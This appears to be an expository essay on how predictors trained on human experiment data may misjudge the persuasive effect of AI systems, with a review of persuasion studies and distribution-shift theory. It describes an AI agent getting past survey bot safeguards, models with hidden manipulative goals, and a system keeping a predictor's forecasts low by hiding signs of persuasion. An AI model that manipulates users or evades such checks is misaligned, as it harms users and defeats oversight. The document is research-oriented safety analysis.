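# How Learned Predictors of Human Judgment Fail on AI-Generated Persuasion, and How the Failure Could Be Detected

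## What learned predictors of human judgment are and what they are trained on

A learned human predictor is a model trained on records of human behaviour to forecast what people will choose, believe or say. The records mostly come from experiments and surveys. For example, a participant reads the odds of two gambles and picks one, or reads a short news item and marks an answer on a scale from 1 to 7. With enough of these records, a neural network or a language model can forecast the answers of people who are not in its data. Psychologists use such models to test theories of choice and to try out experiments before paying to run them.

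The same models could also forecast the effect of an influence attempt, meaning a message or conversation intended to change what a person believes or does. AI systems now write such messages, and a developer or regulator who wants to limit how much a system influences its users needs to estimate that effect in advance. A predictor of human judgment is the obvious tool, but its accuracy for this purpose is doubtful because its training data contain very little that resembles an AI system trying to persuade someone.

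### Networks trained on a single task

The first predictors of human choice were formulas. In expected utility theory, a rational chooser takes the gamble with the highest value of Σ p·u(x), where p is the probability of each outcome and u(x) is its worth to the chooser. People depart from this rule in consistent ways. To account for this, prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces the sum with V = Σ π(p)·v(x), where π adjusts the probabilities and v depends on whether the chooser sees an outcome as a gain or a loss. A few hundred data points are enough to set the few adjustable numbers in a formula like this. A neural network has thousands of such numbers and starts with no assumptions about gambles, so it needs far more data.

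Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, collected such data on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their dataset, choices13k, covers 13,006 pairs of gambles drawn at random from a large space of possible problems. Each participant did 20 problems, 16 of them with feedback on what both gambles had paid, and received 75 cents plus a tenth of the winnings from one problem. In a typical record, option L has an 80 percent chance of paying 10 points and otherwise loses 25, while option B has an 80 percent chance of paying 5 points and otherwise pays nothing. The person presses B five times in a row.

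The network receives only the numbers that define the two gambles, with no information about that person, and predicts the share of people who will choose one of them. The best network that Bourgin and colleagues tried had fewer than 10,000 parameters and a mean squared error of 0.0091 on problems held out from training, against 0.0402 for linear regression. The square root of 0.0091 is about 0.095, so the predicted share typically missed the observed share by nine or ten percentage points. Much of that error may be noise in the observed share. Only about 16 people answered each problem, and when opinion is evenly split, the share in a sample that small will vary by chance by roughly 6 to 12 points, depending on how similar each person's five presses are.

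*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a forecasting contest that produced CPC18, an older dataset of the same kind. Participants in a laboratory made 25 choices in each of 30 gamble problems, and competing teams forecast the choice rates on 60 problems the teams had not seen. The winner gave a machine-learning algorithm the forecasts of a psychological model called BEAST, along with features based on the model's parts. The winning forecasts were about as accurate as using the average choice of 24 people to predict the next person's. The one entry that used no psychological theory came 16th out of 20. Bourgin and colleagues found a similar benefit from training their network on BEAST's forecasts before training it on human data. With 1 percent of the human data, this reduced the error from 0.039 to 0.016, but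 with all of the data the advantage nearly disappeared.

### Language models fine-tuned on many experiments

The second family of predictors starts from a language model, which can process text as a network for gambles cannot, and trains it further on human answers, a step known as fine-tuning. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) froze Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B and added new parameters equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. They trained these on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had rewritten by hand as plain text. Each record covers one participant's whole session, starting with the instructions and followed by every trial and key press in order. Double angle brackets mark the key presses. On each trial of one experiment, the participant sees three objects, such as a prune, nail polish and a diskette, and presses the key for the odd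 one out (the diskette, in this case). Training scores the model only on its predictions of the marked responses, not on its predictions of other text such as the instructions.

On participants held out from training, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised psychological formulas. These figures correspond to geometric-average probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 percent for the response a person actually made. Part of Centaur's advantage comes from its input, which includes everything the same person did earlier in the session. When it predicted each response without that history, in choices13k and in an experiment on sums of money now or later, it did only as well as the specialised formulas, at roughly half of the estimated ceiling. Someone forecasting the effect of one message on a stranger has no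 earlier responses from that person to use.

Psych-101 is also less varied than its 160 experiments might suggest. The odd-one-out task supplies about a quarter of all its choices. Three studies (that task, choices13k, and one on choosing between money now and money later) supply about 61 percent of the participants. Binz and colleagues say the dataset focuses largely on learning and decision-making, and they list social psychology among the domains still to be added.

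Socrates, a pair of smaller models from Stanford, comes closer to persuasion. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained it on SocSci210, a dataset drawn from an archive of survey experiments that the US National Science Foundation supports. Each record contains a description of the participant, the text and question they read, and their answer. For example, a 42-year-old conservative woman with a high income reads a headline about how few young Americans have savings, then rates from 1 to 7 how worried she is about the economy. Because the original researchers randomly assigned people to different texts, the records contain real persuasive effects, meaning the average changes in belief or behaviour that an influence attempt causes, measured against a control group. All answers are choices on a scale or between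 two options, and the dataset has no free text or conversation. An automated agent assembled it without human correction and succeeded with 210 of 321 studies. A study counted as a success if the agent's code ran and returned something, so some answers could be paired with the wrong text.

The newest model of this family is Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They trained it on questionnaires, essays, online posts and 63 experiments, and held out another 15 experiments for testing. In one training task, for example, the model receives a person's World Values Survey answers about family and work and predicts how justifiable that person finds cheating on taxes. Individual answers from experiments are rarely public, so Ye and colleagues invented respondents whose answers match the published averages, spreads and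 effects. About 23,000 of the training records come from these invented respondents, and they contain no information about how real individuals varied beyond what was in the published summaries.

For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101, with contributions from many laboratories. It adds studies of children and of several cultures, along with each participant's age, nationality and questionnaire scores.

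| Dataset | Tasks | People | Responses | Source of participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC18 | 270 gamble problems | 926 | 694,500 | Mostly undergraduates at two Israeli universities |
| choices13k | 13,006 gamble problems | 13,735 (in the Psych-101 copy) | 242,879 judgments | Mechanical Turk |
| Psych-101 | 160 experiments | 60,092 | 10,681,650 | Existing public datasets, with a strong Western bias |
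| Psych-201 | Hundreds of experiments | 208,021 | 25,906,599 | Broader in age and nationality than Psych-101 |
| SocSci210 | 210 survey experiments | 400,491 | 2.9 million | Nationally representative US samples |
| Chiron's data | 36 domains and 78 experiments | 288,307 records, some of them synthetic | 1,411,750 | Questionnaires, essays, online posts, invented respondents |

### Language models prompted to answer as a person

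The third family uses no training on behavioural data. The user describes a person to an ordinary chat model and asks how that person would answer a question. In one prompt that Kolluri and colleagues print, the model has to answer as a 29-year-old woman, never married, somewhat liberal, with some college education, who lives in a household of six and has only a mobile phone. It then reads a paragraph about a school-leaver called Emily and returns a number from 1 to 6. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions produces a simulated survey. The method is popular because it is cheap and works for any question that fits into a prompt.

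Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to test whether describing a participant helps a model predict what that participant does. They began each transcript with interview-style questions and answers about age, gender, nationality, education and diagnosis. The benefit ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations depending on the model, so the descriptions made almost no difference. This result is consistent with earlier findings that described personas can reproduce the answers of whole groups, but it casts doubt on the idea that the model is simulating the individual described.

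The other reason is that developers train raw language models further to turn them into chat assistants, and in the same tests this made the models worse at predicting people in every family examined. The loss was small (0.11 standard deviations on average for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason), but it has grown with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. So although assistants are easier to prompt, they may predict people less well than the raw models they were made from, and choosing a newer assistant does not obviously help.

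### Who the participants are

Any predictor trained on behaviour describes the people in its records. In CPC18 these were mostly students in their twenties at the Technion and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who earned about 11 dollars for 45 minutes. In choices13k they were crowd workers. Academic studies on crowd-work sites typically recruit in the United States and Britain, and according to the Centaur paper, Psych-101 as a whole leans strongly towards Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. SocSci210 is better in this respect because its samples represent adults in the United States, though not in any other country.

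Crowd workers also take part in many studies, and someone who has seen dozens of gambling tasks and attention checks may answer differently from a newcomer. The only exclusion rule that Bourgin and colleagues report was to drop anyone who chose the same side of the screen more than 80 percent of the time. Workers are also not always the people their accounts identify. Litman, whose research appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk identities. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who knew little English and wanted the money.

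Since 2025 researchers have also argued about survey answers written by AI. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys and tested it against the usual safeguards, including logic puzzles and questions designed to catch machines. It got past them 99.8 percent of the time. The test shows that AI can evade these safeguards, but doesn't measure how often this happens in real surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a later study found text that was probably not written by a human in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but in around 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth. The survey company Prolific paid for that study and made the detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that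 Westwood overstates the danger and conflates separate risks. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

On this evidence, contamination is probably low in most panels and serious in a few. It cannot have affected CPC18 or choices13k, whose participants answered years before chatbots could take a survey, but it could affect new data, including any collected to check an existing predictor. Contamination is also likely to be harder to detect in such data than in the study of written answers, because a key press or a number from 1 to 7 gives a detector much less information than a paragraph.

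### Limits on how far a system may move people

Some rules against manipulation restrict content, such as bans on false statements or threats. A reviewer can check these by reading the message, but they miss a lot of manipulation because a selection of true statements can also mislead. An effect-based specification limits how much an AI system may change people's beliefs or choices. It covers any means of persuasion, including ones nobody has thought of, but a reviewer can't tell whether the system complies just by reading the message. The effect is the difference between what people believe after the message and what they would have believed without it, and nobody can observe both for the same person.

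A randomized experiment solves this for groups, but it takes days and costs money for every message. A system that writes a new message for every user would need to run a new experiment before each reply, on people who resemble that user. A learned predictor is appealing because it can forecast the persuasive effect before the message is sent. It predicts the average belief of people who see the message and of people who do not, and the difference between the two is the predicted effect.

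Suppose a specification allows an average shift of at most 5 percentage points (pp) towards the position that the system argues for. The predictor forecasts a shift of 3 pp for some message, which looks safe, but its error may reach 4 pp on new kinds of material. Two smaller errors can add up to that, for example if the forecast is 2 pp too high for the control group and 2 pp too low for the group that saw the message. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from −1 to 7 pp. If it is 7, the system has broken the limit but passed the check, so the guarantee is void.

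The true effect τ is at most f + e, where f is the forecast and e is the largest amount by which the true effect can exceed it. The check can therefore guarantee an effect of at most 5 percentage points (pp) only when f + e ≤ 5. If e is 4 pp, the check must block every message with a forecast above 1 pp.

Overestimates do not appear in this inequality. If a message would move people by 2 pp and the forecast is 6, the check blocks it, so the user loses a harmless answer but the limit still holds. Overestimating does make the system less useful, and a predictor that put every effect at 100 pp would never let a violation through but would make the system useless. The operator will notice this problem from the number of blocked replies, whereas an underestimate goes undetected unless someone measures the real effect. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompted language models overestimated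 experimental effects by a factor of 2 to 10. This tendency errs on the safe side only if it holds for the particular messages that a system sends, and a model that overestimates on average can still badly underestimate some effects.

The weak point of the calculation is the error bound e, which has to be estimated from data. A bound estimated from gambles or survey texts covers only gambles or survey texts. A limit on the average shift can also hide large effects on some people, even when the forecast is exact. A mean shift of 3 pp could be 3 pp for everyone, or 30 pp for one person in ten and nothing for the rest.

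### Optimized, personalized and multi-turn influence

Three features set the influence attempts of AI systems apart from the material in these datasets.

An influence attempt is optimized when a search process has selected it for its effect. For example, a system might write 50 versions of a charity appeal, score each by its expected donations, and send the best one. The gambles in choices13k were drawn at random, so they were not selected for their effect on people. Researchers wrote the texts in SocSci210, often hoping for an effect, but they compared fewer than six versions per study on average (1,194 conditions across 210 studies).

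Persuasion is personalized when its content depends on facts about the recipient. A system that knows a user is a nurse on night shifts could argue for a vaccine by talking about her patients and her broken sleep, and give her brother quite different reasons. SocSci210 records who each participant was, but participants were randomly assigned the texts they read, so the dataset contains no cases in which someone chose an argument to fit the person.

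Persuasion is multi-turn when it unfolds over several exchanges and each message responds to the last reply. For example, a user says that an electric car costs too much, the system answers with fuel savings, the user brings up the battery, and the system turns to the warranty. Psych-101 has long sessions, some with hundreds of steps, so the training data for a model like Centaur already includes long interactions. But participants in those sessions typically respond to a slot machine or a list of words, which follows rules that the experimenter fixed beforehand and does not change its approach when a participant is unconvinced.

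## Persuasion experiments: how AI influence differs from the training data

Researchers have run controlled experiments in which AI systems argue with people, and measured how much these features add to the persuasive effect. The experiments don't test how well a model like Centaur or Socrates would have predicted people's responses. But they show which conditions change the effect and by how much, so they can indicate where a prediction is likely to be wrong.

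### Conversations and static messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments of this kind. They collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Each participant first rated their agreement with a position, for example on public-sector pay, by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a model instructed to argue for the position, and answered the same questions again. A control group answered the questions without a persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

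Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. Conversation moved people further than the message did, by 2.94 percentage points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also give these gains as 41 and 52 percent, which implies that a message moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by a little over 10.

The survey texts in SocSci210 resemble the static message, not the conversation. If a predictor trained on such texts forecast the message's effect perfectly, the same forecast would be about 3 pp too low for a conversation on the same issue, more than half of the 5 pp that the example specification allows. The comparison doesn't show why conversation works better. Seven turns contain much more text than one short message, so the extra effect could come from answering people's objections or from telling them more.

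### Personal information

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested personalization in three ways. In the first experiment, they gave the model the participant's starting rating and written explanation of it. Later they used nine further facts, including age, education, party and trust in AI, either to fine-tune the persuading model or to help a second model choose among the persuading model's possible replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 percentage point.

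The average gain of 0.43 pp is good evidence that personalization matters less than many people feared. Ignoring it would add less than half a percentage point to a predictor's average error. However, the models had no information about participants' health, money, friends or earlier conversations, which an assistant might have after long use. The comparison group also conversed with a model, which could adapt to whatever people revealed about themselves. The 0.43 pp therefore measures the benefit of having some facts in advance, and the total benefit of tailoring arguments to a person could be larger.

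Other research on personalization is less consistent. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile persuaded significantly better than generic ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that studies disagree partly because they define personalization differently. I expect small average gains from using basic demographic facts, but the experiments don't rule out larger gains from richer data.

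### Facts, instructions and model updates

The choice of instructions affected persuasion more than personal data did. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions for each conversation. Some told it to use a technique from persuasion research, such as storytelling or moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, were both less effective than this general instruction.

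Instructions that led to more checkable claims also tended to persuade better. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with only eight instructions to compare, its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers also randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, so other changes the instructions caused could explain part of the effect.

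When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Inaccuracy does not seem to persuade people in itself, since telling a model to invent information did not significantly increase its persuasiveness.

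A developer can also change a model's persuasiveness without intending to. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.62 percentage points (pp) and the March 2025 version by 11.76 pp, though the two are thought to be the same size and differ only in their later training. If an operator had checked a predictor's forecasts against the older version, those forecasts could have been about 3 pp too low for the newer one, even with the same users, topics and instructions.

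Selecting for persuasion widens the gap. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and used it to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects. The observed effect in these conversations was 15.9 pp overall and 26.5 pp among people who had initially disagreed with the position, compared with an average of 9.4 pp across all conditions. A predictor that is accurate for the average conversation could therefore be badly wrong about the conversations a system would choose in order to persuade. Another part of the experiment tests this kind of selection more directly, by having a reward model choose each reply for its predicted effect.

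### Effects beyond those of human persuaders

Most older records of persuasion involve people persuading people. To compare AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched participants live with one or the other without telling them which. The project used six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The first three experiments covered ten UK policies, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

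The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the best performers from a four-round tournament of 1,154 people, and competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after training with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. A third experiment used professional canvassers from a fundraising company.

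| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control, pp (95% interval) | AI's effect minus theirs, pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
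| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI models moved people by about 13 pp, more than any group of humans did. Group averages could hide a few exceptional individuals, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 pp, from a coached debater, still 4 pp below the AI average.

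This matters because a predictor's forecasts depend on the effects in its training data. Some methods, such as decision trees, forecast by averaging past cases, so they can't predict an effect larger than the largest average in that data. A neural network can, but it has little data from which to learn how large the effect should be. Training on noisy results also tends to pull forecasts towards the middle of the range. A predictor trained on human conversations with effects of 5 to 10 pp will probably underestimate a conversation that moves people by 13 pp, and underestimates are the errors that let a system exceed its limit.

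Not every dataset has such a narrow range. A survey experiment can produce a large difference by changing the facts of an invented story, and SocSci210 may contain cases like this. But a predictor that has learned how people judge different stories may not have learned how much an argument can change their views on a real policy.

Some evidence suggests that AI persuades people by the same means as humans and just uses more of them. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 pp, −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion across 13 human and AI conditions. If so, AI persuasion would be less of a problem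 for a predictor, which could learn the relationship between claims and persuasion from human conversations and extend it to AI.

But the relationship doesn't always hold. Slowing the AI down reduced its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and its persuasive effect by 4.2 pp. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims than before their training, a 54 percent increase, which implies about 4.6 claims per conversation. They were as persuasive as the slowed AI with well under half as many claims. A predictor that relied on claim counts would predict a lead of 3 or 4 pp for the slowed AI. Counting claims probably helps, but it isn't accurate enough to enforce a limit of 5 pp.

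Forecasts of belief may also be of little use for predicting behaviour. In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share donated by 21.3 percentage points and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6, a difference of 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues instructed the model to explain what individual donations achieve. They chose a different strategy from the one used for policies because earlier research had found that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act.

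The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The same conversations would therefore exceed a 5 pp limit on the day but not months later. Survey experiments usually measure attitudes right after participants read the text, so a predictor trained on them can forecast only the immediate effect.

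### Differences in wording

AI-written persuasion also reads differently from human-written persuasion. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written persuasive texts in six languages. They started with human-written texts from news articles, diplomats' posts on X, and a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four language models paraphrased each text, rewrote it to persuade more openly or more subtly, or wrote a new one from a one-sentence summary.

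They then compared 196 features of the human and AI versions of 1,500 English texts. For each feature, they divided the average difference between paired texts by the standard deviation of those differences. The AI texts typically used a greater variety of content words, repeated themselves less, and had fewer function words such as articles and pronouns. The variety of content words differed by 0.82 standard deviations when GPT-4.1 Mini paraphrased a human text and by 1.41 when it wrote a new one. If the differences follow a bell curve, a value of 1.41 means the AI text has the greater variety in about 92 percent of pairs.

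So the inputs to a predictor change when AI writes the message, and the change is large enough to measure without asking readers. Modzelewski and colleagues did not test persuasion, so their results don't show whether the change affects readers. They also didn't separate the style of AI persuasion from the style of AI writing in general. A predictor might handle a wider vocabulary without losing accuracy.

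More worryingly, language models that had to label texts as persuasive or not scored about 20 percent lower on texts that models had rewritten to persuade subtly than on the human originals. The score combines missed cases and false alarms. On texts that AI wrote from a summary, they scored about 10 percent higher than on the originals. If a predictor relies on obvious signs of persuasion, a system could keep the predictor's forecasts low by hiding those signs, though it is unknown whether the subtle versions persuade people as well as the originals do.

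### Topics, countries and participants

Most of the evidence so far concerns political opinions in Britain, but Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. A second group talked to a model with the same goal but no such instructions, and a third read one-sided information cards. The researchers recorded whether people strengthened or reversed their initial view and whether they would act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

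The results varied by topic:

- In public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards at strengthening and reversing beliefs and at getting people to commit to an action such as signing a petition. They did not significantly increase donations.
- In finance, both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did and led more people to stake money on their choice.
- In health, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The model with those instructions reversed more beliefs than either alternative.

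Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made Gemini less engaging on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, so the model looked weaker by comparison. Either way, a predictor tested on political conversations could overestimate the model's advantage in health and underestimate it in finance.

Manipulative techniques were a poor predictor of belief change. The model with manipulative instructions used them in 30.3 percent of its policy replies and the other model in 8.8 percent, but both changed people's beliefs at about the same rate. Beliefs tended to change less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. These correlations don't establish cause, since a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

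Outcomes also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 were statistically significant, whereas most comparisons between the United States and the United Kingdom were not. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to take action. A model trained in one country to forecast behaviour from beliefs may therefore fail in another. However, the tests combined the experimental conditions within each country, and people in different countries saw different policies, so the results do not establish that the AI's persuasive effect differed by country.

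*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. On average there was almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, −0.05 to 0.09), but sampling error could not explain about 76 percent of the variation between estimates. Together, the AI model, the topic and whether people had a conversation statistically accounted for 82 percent of the variation between studies.

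The 82 percent figure is weak evidence that context makes persuasion predictable, because it comes from fitting six numbers to 12 estimates. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may be overfitted, meaning that it describes chance features of these studies that would not recur in others. None of the factors was significant on its own, and the combined model predicts that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than GPT-4, which seems unlikely. The evidence that results vary is much stronger than the evidence about why they vary. The average of zero is also out of date as a description of current systems. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages, most of them written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Only one study used personalization.

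Participants in nearly all of this research came from paid online panels, as did many of the people in the predictors' training data, so differences in effect between a message and a conversation can't be due to a different kind of participant. For the same reason, the experiments provide little evidence about people who would never join a panel. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-filled political conversations without being paid. The effects could therefore be smaller in ordinary use, in which case a predictor trained on paid participants would overestimate them, which is the safer error. But people who choose to consult an assistant about their own health or money may be more open to its advice than a panel member is to arguments about a randomly assigned policy.

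### Repeated encounters

People who use the same assistant every day also learn what to expect from it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes how people respond to the assistant. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI advisor. In the first four discussions, the advisor argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The experiment used the fifth discussion to measure how much participants still relied on the advisor.

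When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the reliable advisor 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, they followed an advisor 48 percent of the time if it had always been wrong and 38 percent if it had always been right, but Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two. Trust mostly started high and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes.

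In these experiments, people's responses changed over repeated encounters, but only once they found out that the advice was wrong. A predictor that receives only the latest message would make the same forecast for someone who has just caught the assistant in four mistakes and someone who has never used it. A model like Centaur, which takes the whole session as input, could in principle distinguish them if its training data included similar histories. In politics people rarely get a clear correct answer, so their trust may change less. The experiments covered only five short discussions of questions with right answers, and the first had only 123 participants, all undergraduates. They can't show what happens to someone's opinions after months with the same assistant, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects they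 measured.

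## What theory says about prediction error under shift

AI influence differs from survey texts in form, wording and the size of its effects, but these differences don't necessarily make a predictor wrong. A model can stay accurate on unfamiliar material or fail on material that looks familiar, depending on what has changed. Learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies when a model fitted to one dataset will work on another, defines these changes exactly and puts some limits on the error they can cause.

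### Changes in inputs, responses and coverage

Let x be a predictor's input, such as a message and some facts about its reader, and let y be the reader's response. In the training data, each pair (x, y) occurs with probability p_old(x)·p_old(y|x), where p_old(x) is how often the input occurs and p_old(y|x) is how often people respond to it with y. A distribution shift is any difference between these probabilities and those in use, p_new(x)·p_new(y|x).

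In a covariate shift, only the inputs change:

p_new(x) ≠ p_old(x), but p_new(y|x) = p_old(y|x).

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces this definition to Shimodaira (2000). For example, 10 percent of the charity appeals in the training data might be long and factual, compared with 80 percent of the appeals an AI system writes. If each appeal persuades just as well as before, this is a covariate shift.

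In a concept shift, people respond differently to the same input, so p_new(y|x) ≠ p_old(y|x). For example, a user who has caught an assistant in several mistakes may reject a health tip that a survey participant would accept.

Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends partly on what x includes. If the predictor also receives the user's history with the assistant, the response to the full input may not have changed. A developer can therefore turn some concept shifts into covariate shifts by recording more about each case. But a longer input is less likely to have a counterpart in the old data.

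Overlap requires that every case in use could also have occurred in training, so p_old(x) > 0 wherever p_new(x) > 0. It fails if some group of inputs B has p_new(B) > 0 and p_old(B) = 0. SocSci210 contains no conversations, so a predictor trained only on it lacks overlap if its inputs in use include conversations where the user replies to the system.

*SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) calls overlap and an unchanged response the two most popular assumptions for applying results to a new population. If both hold, researchers can work out the average effect in the new population from the old experiment and a description of the new people, without measuring new responses.

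Overlap only needs to hold for the features of a text that affect people's responses. It can't hold for the exact wording, since no survey contains the same 200 words that a system is about to send. If the only such features were the topic and the number of factual claims, a survey covering all combinations of the two would be enough. But nobody has a complete list of these features, so any claim of overlap for persuasive text rests partly on judgment.

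### Reweighting the old data

Under a covariate shift, a developer can correct a predictor, or an estimate of its error, by giving more weight to the old cases that are common in the new setting. This is called importance weighting. If ℓ(x, y) is the predictor's error on one case, its average error in use is

Σ p_new(x)·p(y|x)·ℓ(x, y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by p_old(x) gives

Σ p_old(x)·p(y|x)·[p_new(x)/p_old(x)]·ℓ(x, y).

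A predictor's expected error on the new data equals a weighted average of its error on the old data, where each case has the weight w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x). The derivation assumes that p(y|x) is the same in both settings, so it doesn't work under concept shift, when p(y|x) changes.

In the charity example, suppose the forecasts miss the measured effect by an average of 1 pp for short appeals and 4 pp for long factual ones. The average error in the old data is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 pp. The weights are 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for short appeals and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for long factual ones. The weighted average is 3.4 pp, which is the true average error in use. An operator using the unweighted figure would underestimate the error by more than half.

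The correction becomes unreliable when the important cases are rare in the old data. Weighting 1,000 old cases gives about the same precision as using n unweighted cases, where n is 1,000 divided by the average of w². The table shows n for the same new setting, in which 80 percent of appeals are factual.

| Factual appeals in the old data | Weight on each | Unweighted cases that 1,000 old cases are worth |
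|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 155 |
| 1% | 80 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 1.6 |
| None | Undefined | None |

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri prove in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that weighted learning works with unbounded weights as long as the average of w² is bounded. According to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), real data often don't meet this condition, and a predictor can depend on a few training cases or even a single one.

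A common remedy is to shrink the weights, for example by taking their square roots. In the first row of the table, this makes the 1,000 cases worth 500 instead of 155, but it lowers the estimated error from the correct 3.4 pp to 2.2 pp. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this trade-off and notes that the best amount of shrinking depends on things the developer doesn't know, such as the severity of the shift. Whenever the predictor is worst on unfamiliar cases, shrinking the weights biases the error estimate downward, which makes a safety check too lenient. Kimura and Hino also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which estimates based on importance weighting consistently underestimated the expected error.

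The developer also has to estimate the weights, which is much harder for text than for two types of appeal. Kimura and Hino warn that these estimates become far less accurate when the two datasets are very different, which is when the correction matters most.

Without overlap, some new cases have no counterpart in the old data, and weighting them would require dividing by zero. These cases are absent from the sum, so the weighted average covers only the new cases that do have counterparts. If half of a system's influence attempts are conversations and the old data contain none, the calculation still produces an estimate, but only for the other half.

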